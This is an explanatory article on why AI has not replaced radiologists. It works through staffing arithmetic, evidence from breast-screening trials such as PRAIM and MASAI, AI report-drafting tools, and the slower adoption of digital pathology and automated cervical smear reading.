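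The forecast may have had some effect even though programmes ignored it. The resident who wrote in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear of AI might discourage students and worsen the shortage. The number of applicants for diagnostic radiology has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to the APDR, the association of residency programme directors. The figures do not show whether fear of AI caused the drop, and there are still about 1.6 applicants for each place.

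A student who starts medical school in 2026 to become a radiologist will finish training in about 2036, and radiologists practise for about 35 years on average. Whether that training is worthwhile depends mostly on what AI can do in the 2040s and 2050s, and the job market of 2026 is weak evidence of that.

### How productive would AI have to make radiologists?

Under the formula in the previous section, the number of radiologists a hospital needs changes in proportion to the number of scans divided by the output per radiologist. Suppose a hospital with 100 radiologists has 25% more scans to read, and AI helps each radiologist read 15% more. The hospital then needs 1.25 ÷ 1.15 = 1.087 times as many radiologists, or about 109.

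The hospital needs fewer radiologists only if output per radiologist grows faster than the number of scans, which in this case means by more than 25%. If output per radiologist grew by 40%, the hospital would need about 89 radiologists.

A gain of 25% requires AI to cut the total time per scan by a fifth. Gans, again following Mousa, puts diagnosis at only about a third of a radiologist's working time, so if AI saves time nowhere else, it has to cut the time spent on diagnosis by 60%. If AI did all of the diagnosis and radiologists needed no time to check it, output would rise by 50%. The hospital would still need about 83 radiologists, provided the rest of their work grew with the number of scans. Some of that work, such as teaching, might not grow. If none of it did, the hospital would need about 67.

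With an existing shortage, output would have to rise even more before any radiologist became surplus. If the hospital had work for 100 radiologists but had been able to hire only 90, the rise would have to be about 39%. Up to that point, AI would shorten the queue and reduce vacancies without anyone losing a job.

The real figures are well short of this. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* covers an analysis of 46 million exams at about 170 US practice sites. Volume rose by about 31% in roughly six years from 2018, while the number of radiologists rose by nearly 24%, which works out to about 6% more exams per radiologist. (Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the rise in caseload as 25%.) The study's average for exams per radiologist per day rose by only 0.6%, from 49.1 to 49.4. By either measure, output per radiologist grew much more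 slowly than demand.

Within that average, the distribution of work among radiologists changed a lot. The busiest quarter went from 56.6 exams a day to 73.9, while the bottom quarter fell from nearly 79 to 54. Some radiologists can evidently read far more than they used to, but the study does not attribute this to AI, and colleagues who slowed down offset the increase.

### Which explanation fits?

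Hinton's own explanation is that demand is elastic, so faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, as in the economists' task-based view. But if AI had made reading much faster by 2024, we would expect higher daily output or shorter waits, and neither appeared. AI may have increased demand in another way, by helping MRI machines capture images from fewer measurements, so that a hospital can scan more patients in a day. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this use in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

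A simpler version of the demand explanation leaves out AI. Americans have more scans because they have grown older and more of them have health insurance. This version fits the figures better. Demand could rise only so far even if reading scans became cheaper, because someone has to perform each scan. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have.

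Many people think AI has not replaced radiologists mainly because they do more than interpret scans. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors, teach and sometimes operate. Hinton admits he misjudged this because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Herpfer argues that when AI speeds up one task, doctors spend more time on the others.

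If this were the main reason, jobs like that of Hinton's student should have been the first to go, but they seem to be doing well. RadBoard analysed 4,333 job listings from early 2026 and found that 49.3% of those from radiology groups owned by private equity did not require the radiologist to be on site, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*. A radiologist who works from home still phones other doctors, but most of the job is reading scans. Radiologists' other work will probably matter more once AI can do the reading, but it does not explain why employers are still competing for people to read scans.

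The software's weaknesses explain more. A tool that finds one disease saves little time if the radiologist has to look at the whole image anyway. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false. Models also perform worse in practice than in development when the images differ from those they were trained on. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, drawing on Mousa's article, gives this as one of the more mundane reasons radiologists are still in demand. A hospital that cannot predict how accurate a product will be on its own patients has good reason not to plan its staffing around that product.

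Rules and liability keep a doctor involved however accurate the software is. The US public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician performs the final read, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. Malpractice insurers are also reluctant to cover diagnosis by software alone. Gans considers this fear reasonable, because a faulty model can harm many more patients than a careless radiologist, who harms one at a time. But requiring a doctor to read every scan does not limit how quickly the doctor reads it, so if accurate AI had been available for most scans, output per radiologist could have risen sharply with every payment rule in place. Fear of liability might have prevented that by making radiologists recheck everything, though this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary distrust of the software.

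The evidence on slow purchasing is mixed. Reports cited by RadBoard say 90% of hospitals have deployed some kind of AI, yet 82.4% of the job listings RadBoard analysed did not mention AI. A hospital can also have an AI product without relying on it. The resident who wrote in The New Republic had a single rudimentary AI package on the workstation in 2024. By contrast, Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology, and that its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Buying AI and hiring radiologists went together at Mayo, but the case is only suggestive, because a famous hospital that attracts patients from far away might have grown anyway.

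Several of these explanations could be true at once. National job totals cannot distinguish between them, but comparisons between hospitals or countries could, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Main reason for non-replacement | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| Rising demand | Hiring stalls wherever the number of scans stops growing |
| Work other than reading | Jobs that consist only of reading shrink first |
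| Weaker performance at new sites | Radiologist hours per scan fall where the software's accuracy holds up, and not where it drops |
| Rules requiring a physician | Hiring slows after a country lets software report alone and pays for the result |
| Fear of liability | Hospitals cut back on checking once a maker or insurer agrees to cover errors |
| Slow purchasing | Hospitals that bought early need fewer radiologist hours per scan than similar hospitals that did not |

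The most useful measurement would be the change in radiologist hours per scan after a hospital bought an AI product, compared with the change at similar hospitals that had not yet bought it. If hours per scan fell and the number of scans rose to match, that would support Hinton's account. If hours per scan did not fall, the software's weaknesses or the doctors' caution would be the better explanation, and removing the rules would change little.

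The most convincing explanation for the years up to 2024 is that demand rose steadily for reasons unrelated to AI, and the software was too narrow to make radiologists much faster. The rules probably had little effect on the number of jobs in that period, since few products could have worked without a doctor. They will matter more as more products become able to do so.

### Early, or wrong?

Hinton is easier to defend than the job figures suggest. In the worked example, AI could raise output by 5%, then 15%, then 24%, and the hospital would still be hiring; its need for radiologists would start to fall only after that. We would therefore expect ten years of rising employment whether AI was never going to transform the work or was going to do so a year later.

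The evidence on output mostly stops in 2024, before tools that draft whole reports arrived. Many of the obstacles are temporary or a matter of choice. Governments can rewrite payment rules, AI makers can agree to share liability, and new models can cover many findings at once. Hinton told Big Technology that AI will keep improving because it can learn from far more images than any radiologist will see, while radiologists will stay about as good as they are. His figure of around a hundred federally approved systems for reading scans is far too low. GRASP Lab's article counts 1,041 authorised AI devices for radiology, though not all of them read scans.

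The survival of radiologists shows only that other workers are safe for now. Gans finds it reassuring and compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, but Hinton's defence is about what happens later.

But this defence can protect almost any forecast. The resident in The New Republic complained that such predictions can always be updated, however often they fail. Hinton's 2023 revision is the easiest of his revisions to check, because it implies that AI will match radiologists sometime between 2033 and 2038.

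Hinton has changed the content of his prediction as well as its date. In his 2026 version, AI reads nearly all the scans while radiologists discuss treatment with patients and do other work. Suppose that in the worked example AI reads 90% of the scans, diagnosis takes up a third of radiologists' time, and the rest of their work grows with the number of scans. The hospital would then need about 88 radiologists where it once had 100. The profession would shrink, but far less than Hinton's coyote comparison implied. His prediction about reading scans may turn out to have been merely early, but for his prediction about jobs to come true as well, radiologists would have to lose much of their other work.

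Radiologists could lose their work to other people rather than to software. *Prediction Machines*, a book that Gans co-wrote, lists roles that humans would keep in medical imaging, such as choosing which image to take and deciding when to override the machine. It leaves open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries in GRASP Lab's article that better AI will tempt hospitals to replace specialist radiologists with primary care doctors. Chen thinks this might work in some cases, but not for most conditions in radiology, because much of the software's performance comes from an expert reviewing its output.

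## How is the reading of scans divided between radiologists and AI today?

In 2026, almost all AI in radiology departments is used by a radiologist who still reads the scan and signs the report. In breast screening, however, AI has begun to replace one of the two people who used to read each mammogram. Software that drafts whole reports is mostly still in testing in the US. It would change radiologists' daily work but not replace them.

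### Authorised devices and devices in use

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the US. On 4 September 2026 it had 1,614 entries, 76% of them (roughly 1,230) in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). At the end of March it had 1,524 entries, 1,164 of them in radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*.

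Many of these devices do not look for disease. Of the 211 devices the FDA added between September 2024 and July 2025, the most common type was software for automated image processing, with 58 clearances, as Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. This type includes tools that outline organs or take measurements. Measurement software might compare the diameter of a lung nodule on two CT scans taken a year apart. This saves the radiologist some tedious work, but the radiologist still checks the figure, decides whether the growth matters and puts it in the report.

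The companies with the most authorisations are GE HealthCare (130), Siemens Healthineers (95) and Philips (58), all of which also make scanners. A hospital may therefore get some of its AI when it replaces a scanner.

The list doesn't show how many hospitals bought a product or whether their radiologists pay attention to it. Most figures on use come from the companies. Aidoc, best known for triage software, has its platform in nearly 2,000 hospitals and has analysed more than 120 million patient cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Triage software has evidently spread widely, but the hospital total counts each hospital once, whether it runs the software on every CT scan or only on scans for suspected stroke.

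Even wide use would not prove that the software helps patients, as an earlier generation of mammography software showed.

### The first detection software

In June 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system made by R2 Technology in California. A laser scanned the mammogram film, and a computer searched the digital copy for possible signs of cancer. The radiologist read the film as usual, then switched on the computer's markers and looked again at the places they highlighted.

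The FDA's announcement gave good reason to expect a benefit. Radiologists were finding about 80 of every 100 cancers in the women they screened. About half of the 20 they missed had visible signs that the radiologist had overlooked. In the manufacturer's studies, the device raised detection to almost 88 in 100, so it seemed to catch most of the overlooked cancers.

Radiologists used the software much more after Medicare increased its payment for it in 2002. In 2001 they used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms, and by 2008 for 74% of those paid for by Medicare. The annual cost passed $400 million.

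The benefit did not appear in everyday practice. A 2007 study compared clinics before and after they adopted the ImageChecker and found that cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, while biopsies rose by about a fifth. The National Cancer Institute publicised estimates that for each additional cancer the software helped to find, clinics recalled 156 healthy women and did 14 unnecessary biopsies. Joshua Fenton, who led the study, thought it unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was sure of its benefits.

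A larger study in 2015 covered 625,625 mammograms from across the US. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reported that the software did not improve accuracy on any measure or in any subgroup of women. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. The study was not randomised, so differences between the clinics could have hidden a small benefit. But 107 of the radiologists read mammograms both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was lower when they used it, which makes a large hidden benefit unlikely. In a commentary on the study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software.

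An earlier randomised trial in England had more encouraging results. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), 31,057 women had their mammograms read by two people, by one person using detection software, or in most cases both ways. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

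This result is hard to reconcile with the American ones. If the software added nothing, one reader using it should have found fewer cancers than two readers did. Perhaps a second reader doesn't add much either. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. In the English trial that would be about a dozen cancers, so the software did not have to contribute much to match a second reader. Readers in a trial may also have taken the software's marks more seriously than busy radiologists who were used to dismissing them.

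Modern software is trained on large collections of mammograms whose outcomes are known, and it gives each examination an overall score. A screening programme can use that score to decide how many people should read the mammogram, whereas no one used the ImageChecker's marks that way. The two largest recent studies of AI in breast screening both used scores, but PRAIM, in Germany, kept both readers, while MASAI, in Sweden, usually kept only one.

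### PRAIM: AI added to two readers

In Germany, two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide together whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 screening sites where radiologists could use Vara's software. The analysis includes 461,818 of the 463,094 women screened there between July 2021 and February 2023, leaving out those with cancelled examinations or missing outcomes.

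The software tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal" because it rated cancer as very unlikely. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. A radiologist first read each of these mammograms without help. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the area of concern and prompted a second look.

Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and radiologists decided whom to recall and submitted every result. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI software.

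Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a 17.6% relative increase. They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

These figures depend on a large statistical adjustment because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram after they could see whether it had tagged the mammogram "normal". Some read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not zoom in on all four images at once. As a result, the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms. Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4.

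The researchers had to change their original analysis plan. The new analysis adjusted for which radiologists had read each mammogram and whether the software had tagged it as normal, and it gave the most weight to radiologists who often read both with and without AI. The researchers also tested the method on a placebo comparison in which AI should have made no difference, and they found almost none. This makes the result more credible, but a gap that grows from 0.4 to 1.0 cancers per 1,000 through adjustment is still weaker evidence than the same gap in a randomised trial. Stefan Bunk, a co-author, is also a co-founder of Vara.

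Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, and treating them would have been unnecessary. Detected invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two or three years of follow-up to tell how much the extra detection helped.

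In the AI group, the safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women involved turned out to have cancer, about 12% of all the cancers found in that group. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

Those 20 women would have received a normal result if the software had been reporting alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged normal, radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers overall than the control group. Vara now has European approval to work this way, but as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, the study tested only AI-supported double reading.

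Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms it had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have saved time, but normal mammograms are presumably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The Swedish trial did remove human readings. Its researchers, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the process went as follows:

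1. Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The company had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms fell at each level.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's opinion, as is normal in that region.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start but read the images before turning on the marks that showed suspicious areas. The marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10.
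4. The radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

With AI, about nine in ten women had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. Only women at high risk still had a second reading. A radiologist still signed off every result, but if a cancer was missed after a single reading, one radiologist would have to explain it where two might have done so before. The hospital allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging to read alone.

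Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692), according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Including readings at meetings, this was about 1,155 per 1,000 women instead of 2,075. The trial didn't measure reading time, so the time saved could be smaller if radiologists took longer when reading alone.

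Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group. Subtracting the cancers leaves 772 and 765 false alarms, so almost all the extra recalls were of women who had cancer. Most of the additional cancers (53 of 76) were invasive, unlike in the German study.

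Finding more cancers is only useful if it prevents harm later, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cancers).

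The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* was subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

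Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this difference was statistically significant. It needs some care, however. The calculation counts only the cancers that came to light at screening or in the interval afterwards:

AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each should have had cancer. AI-supported screening probably found some cancers that would otherwise have appeared at a later screening round, or never. Finding either kind raises the sensitivity figure, but early detection helps only women whose cancer would have grown, not those whose cancer would have stayed harmless. The next rounds of screening should help to separate the two, since cancers found early will be missing from later rounds.

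In the Swedish trial, sixteen radiologists at one centre did all the reading, with one brand of mammography machine. The German study had 119 radiologists and machines from five makers. So the Swedish trial gives much better evidence that the AI caused the difference, while the German study better shows how AI fares in a range of ordinary clinics. In Sweden, the software failed to process 342 mammograms, which then went to standard double reading. A programme that cuts its staff to match the AI workflow would have little capacity for double reading during a longer failure.

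### Has AI replaced the second reader in national programmes?

AI can replace the second reader in two ways. It can sort mammograms so that most need only one human reader, as it did in Sweden's trial. Or it can read every mammogram independently and send a case for discussion even if the radiologist thinks it is normal.

A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as an independent reader. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, though either difference could be due to chance, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists and the AI all assessed each mammogram, and a high AI score alone could send a case for discussion. The researchers calculated afterwards what one radiologist and the AI would have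 achieved, so they could not observe how a radiologist reads without a colleague to catch mistakes.

Sweden has gone furthest towards routine use. Lång told Lund University that many Swedish regions had started to introduce AI-supported screening and that more would follow. Lång said the barrier to adoption was low because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Each region decides for itself, so Sweden has no single national arrangement.

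In routine screening in Denmark, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and readers' workload fell by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The review calls this "AI-assisted double reading", but the fall in workload suggests that many mammograms no longer had two human readers.

AI is common in German breast screening but has not replaced the second reader. Vara's press release put its software's share of the organised screening programme at more than 50%, while its chief executive put it at more than 60%, as The Next Web noted. Neither figure is much of a guide to how far AI has reduced human reading, because two radiologists may still read a mammogram that the software has processed.

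Norway is at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study that applied AI to 30,724 past examinations from the national programme. The researchers calculated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. They presented this as a possible future arrangement.

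South Korea has one reader per mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study there in which radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. The large reduction in readings in Sweden was possible because Swedish screening started with two readers. A country with one reader can use AI to find more cancers, but it cannot remove a reading without leaving some women with no human reader.

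The Swedish trial measured how many readings the AI saved, but it cannot show what will happen to the time this frees for radiologists. Jessie Gommers, lead author of the interval-cancer paper, suggested in AJMC (2026) that they could spend it on other clinical tasks and shorten waiting times. That would fit Abbott's idea of a profession giving up routine work to concentrate on harder cases. If screening programmes hired fewer radiologists instead, the economists' task-based view would explain the change better.

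### From reading an image to approving a text

Detection software often improves accuracy without making radiologists faster. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study of mammography AI in which sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Readers took about two and a half minutes per case with or without the software. Companies that want to save radiologists' time have therefore turned to report writing.

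Some reporting tools work only with the radiologist's words. The radiologist looks at the scan and dictates the findings, and the software writes the "impression", the short conclusion that the referring doctor is most likely to read. Rad AI says its product of this kind saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, according to Imaging Technology News. The radiologist can check the impression against the findings they just dictated.

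The newer tools draft report text directly from the image. Aidoc's First Read does this for chest X-rays, and Harrison.ai's software also uses earlier images, previous reports and the patient's history. The FDA gave both products "breakthrough" designations in 2026, but only 16% of products with that designation have ever received marketing authorisation, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026). Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four designated products, but not for the drafting software.

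The measured time savings are promising, but most were reported by the AI companies themselves. In a pilot study by Harrison.ai, radiologists who saw an AI draft finished their reports in 49% less time. The hospital study of AI-drafted X-ray reports described earlier, which took place in live practice, also found a time saving.

The effect of Harrison.ai's 49% saving would depend on how much of a radiologist's day it applied to. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Imaging Technology News that reporting used to take up 75% to 80% of the day. If the saving applied to 75% of the day, each radiologist could read about 58% more scans. If it applied to only a third, the share that Gans gives for diagnosis, the increase would be about 20%. In the previous section's worked example, a hospital needed fewer radiologists only once output rose by more than 25%. The first estimate is well above that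 threshold and the second is below it, so the software could either reduce the number of radiologists needed or only shorten the queue. Rad AI's saving of an hour per shift would raise output by 12.5%, also below the threshold.

Some companies are now building radiology practices around such tools. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. One of them, Frontier Radiology, uses Harrison.ai's FrontierOS, a reporting system that includes AI dictation. Harrison.ai's November announcement also advertised jobs at Frontier, which was still recruiting radiologists.

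An AI draft changes the order of a radiologist's work. Without one, the radiologist searches the image, decides what is there and then dictates the report, so the report is a record of the search. When AI has drafted the report, the radiologist starts with the text and compares it with the image. If the draft describes a pneumothorax, the radiologist can look at the edge of the lung and confirm or delete the sentence within seconds.

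Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the same draft omits the faint nodule behind the collarbone. Nothing in the text directs the radiologist to that spot, so finding the nodule requires searching the whole film as though there were no draft. A radiologist who does this every time saves the time spent dictating and formatting the report, but little of the time spent reading the scan. Larger savings probably require a less thorough search, which is safe only if the draft leaves out very little.

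Drafts could also help careful radiologists catch abnormalities they would otherwise miss. In Harrison.ai's internal tests on 14 urgent or important findings, its drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without AI had missed. But the tests didn't measure how often radiologists notice what the software has left out, which also matters when they approve a draft.

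## Why has pathology taken a different course?

An X-ray or CT scan is already a computer file when it reaches the radiologist, so a hospital that buys AI mainly has to connect the software. A pathologist's slides are glass, so someone has to photograph each one at high magnification before software can analyse it, and most American laboratories still don't do this. Pathology has therefore taken up AI more slowly than radiology. The exception is the cervical smear. As early as 1998, the FDA let a machine set smear slides aside as normal without a human reading them.

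### From glass to screen

When radiology departments went digital, they stopped buying and storing film. Pathology laboratories save much less, because they still have to cut, stain and keep the glass slide, and scanning is an extra step. Paxton explains that, besides the scanner, a laboratory needs software to display and organise the images, and possibly cloud storage. In one FDA submission, the median slide image took up about 1.5 gigabytes. At that size, a laboratory that scanned 1,000 slides a day on 250 days a year would add about 375 terabytes a year.

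Cost was the obstacle laboratories mentioned most often in a survey covered by HIT Consultant (2022), and American insurers paid nothing extra for digital work. New billing codes for slide scanning had just appeared, but a code doesn't guarantee payment. According to CAP Today's *Digital pathology leaders on momentum and AI*, some pathology departments find the money for a scanner themselves and then have to get the project past the hospital's IT staff. Some practice owners pay with their own money. AI could make the expense worthwhile, but a laboratory has to spend most of the money before it can find out whether it does.

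Few American laboratories use scanned slides for primary diagnosis, in which the pathologist diagnoses from a screen instead of a microscope. In the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026), 26% of 378 practice leaders said their practice scanned slides. Of those practices, 57% (15% of all practices surveyed) used the scans for primary diagnosis. KLAS, a company that surveys users of health technology, counts whole healthcare organisations rather than practices, and estimates that fewer than 15% of those in the US have started to adopt digital pathology, according to The Pathologist. Paxton reported an older, lower estimate of about 10% of academic centres and under 1% of community hospitals.

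Parts of Europe are well ahead, including France and the Netherlands. KLAS's *Digital Pathology 2026* attributes this partly to centralised health systems and broader regulatory clearances. Scotland and Northern Ireland had scanned nearly all their tissue slides by 2024, while Wales lagged behind, according to a Welsh health service document described by Dark Daily.

### Machines that read smears in the 1990s

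For a cervical smear, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory technologist called a cytotechnologist searches the slide for abnormal ones. A slide may contain a handful of these among tens of thousands of normal cells. Because the work is tedious and most slides are normal, it was an obvious target for automation long before anyone scanned tissue biopsies.

Two American products, PAPNET and NeoPath's AutoPap, reached the market in 1995 as a second check on slides that a technologist had already called negative. PAPNET used a neural network to pick out the most suspicious cells and showed pictures of them to a person, who decided what they were. Its maker went bankrupt in 1999. AutoPap later became FocalPoint.

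NeoPath also wanted AutoPap to read slides first. The FDA's advisers rejected this in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the company returned with new data. The FDA approved this use in 1998 after a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. AutoPap was more accurate overall than existing practice, missing fewer abnormalities and raising fewer false alarms, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

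The approval, reproduced by the device database beudamed, let AutoPap identify up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review and required it to select at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories could not use it on slides from women they had designated as high risk. A qualified supervisor or the laboratory's manager or director had to oversee the staff who ran it.

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 smears. Under the federal rules described earlier, technologists would read all of them and someone would re-examine at least 10% of the negatives, for a total of up to 1,100 readings. With AutoPap, technologists would read 750 slides and reread 150. If those rereadings replaced the 10% sample, the total would be 900, a saving of about 18%, which is less than the headline figure of a quarter.

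AutoPap was autonomous AI, since no doctor read the slides it set aside. But it didn't take that work from doctors, because pathologists had delegated it to technologists decades before. In Abbott's terms, AutoPap entered pathologists' jurisdiction through work they had already subordinated, which may be why it provoked less of a contest than a machine that cleared biopsies would.

Later systems gave people more to do, and the newest, Hologic's Genius, is less autonomous than the smear reader from 1998. FocalPoint GS guides the technologist to selected parts of the slide. Health Imaging's *FDA grants PMA for BD FocalPoint GS Imaging System* attributes a third of false-negative smears to errors in screening and interpretation. Most of the others happen because the abnormal cells never reached the slide, which no reading machine can correct. Genius, which the FDA authorised in January 2024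 after a study of 1,994 slides, uses AI to choose cells and arrange them in a gallery. A cytotechnologist or pathologist looks at the gallery for every case and can open the whole slide or go back to the microscope, according to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*.

Changes in cervical screening threatened cytotechnologists' work more than automation did. Guidelines lengthened the time between smears, and many screening programmes began to test first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancers. In those programmes, laboratories need to examine cells only from the minority of women who test positive. These changes would have reduced the number of slides even if people still read every one, so it is hard to tell how many jobs automation eliminated.

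The machines complicated the limit of 100 slides a day. US regulators count a slide as half if the technologist looks only at the areas the machine has selected, which could allow 200 a day. That pace might be safe only for faster technologists. Under Hologic's (2023) instructions for Genius, the laboratory's technical supervisor must set a limit for each technologist.

By the 1990s, lawsuits over missed smears were familiar to American laboratories. When a technologist misses abnormal cells, a court can ask whether a careful technologist would have seen them. Nobody looked at a slide that AutoPap set aside, so the natural questions are whether the laboratory ran the machine as approved, kept high-risk slides out of it and checked its performance. These questions about oversight point to the laboratory and the maker rather than an individual reader.

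### Approving the screen and approving the AI

A company can obtain FDA clearance for software that displays slides without showing that any AI can make a diagnosis from them. News reports often blur this distinction. When PathAI's AISight Dx received clearance in June 2025, MedTech Spectrum's *PathAI Secures FDA Clearance for AISight® Dx Diagnostic Platform* called it "a significant step forward in the adoption of AI-powered digital pathology".

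The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for AISight Dx describes software for viewing pathology images. The pathologist uses it to open the case, zoom in, measure and annotate, then makes the diagnosis and submits the report. The software does not detect cancer. The FDA also leaves the pathologist to decide when it is necessary to go back to the microscope.

PathAI's study tested whether pathologists do as well on a screen as at a microscope. Three pathologists read 258 cases both ways, at least once for each of two scanners, and independent pathologists compared their answers with the original hospital's diagnosis. They counted a disagreement as major if it would change the patient's care. With the first scanner, the major disagreement rate was 9.50% at the microscope and 9.23% on the screen. Given the margin of error, the rate on the screen could be at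 most 2.52 percentage points higher, within the study's preset limit of 4. With the second scanner, the rates were 9.58% at the microscope and 8.40% on the screen.

Reading slides on a screen passed the test. More strikingly, in nearly one reading in ten, a pathologist using a microscope disagreed with the signed diagnosis in a way that mattered to the patient. Some of those signed diagnoses may have been wrong, which is also a problem for any study that scores AI against a pathologist's opinion. Researchers usually try to reduce this problem by asking several experts.

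Viewers still matter for AI because laboratories can't use most diagnostic software without one. More became available in August 2026, when the FDA cleared Proscia's platform for primary diagnosis, according to Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026). Leica's clearances that month included AI software, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026), but that software checks image quality rather than detecting cancer.

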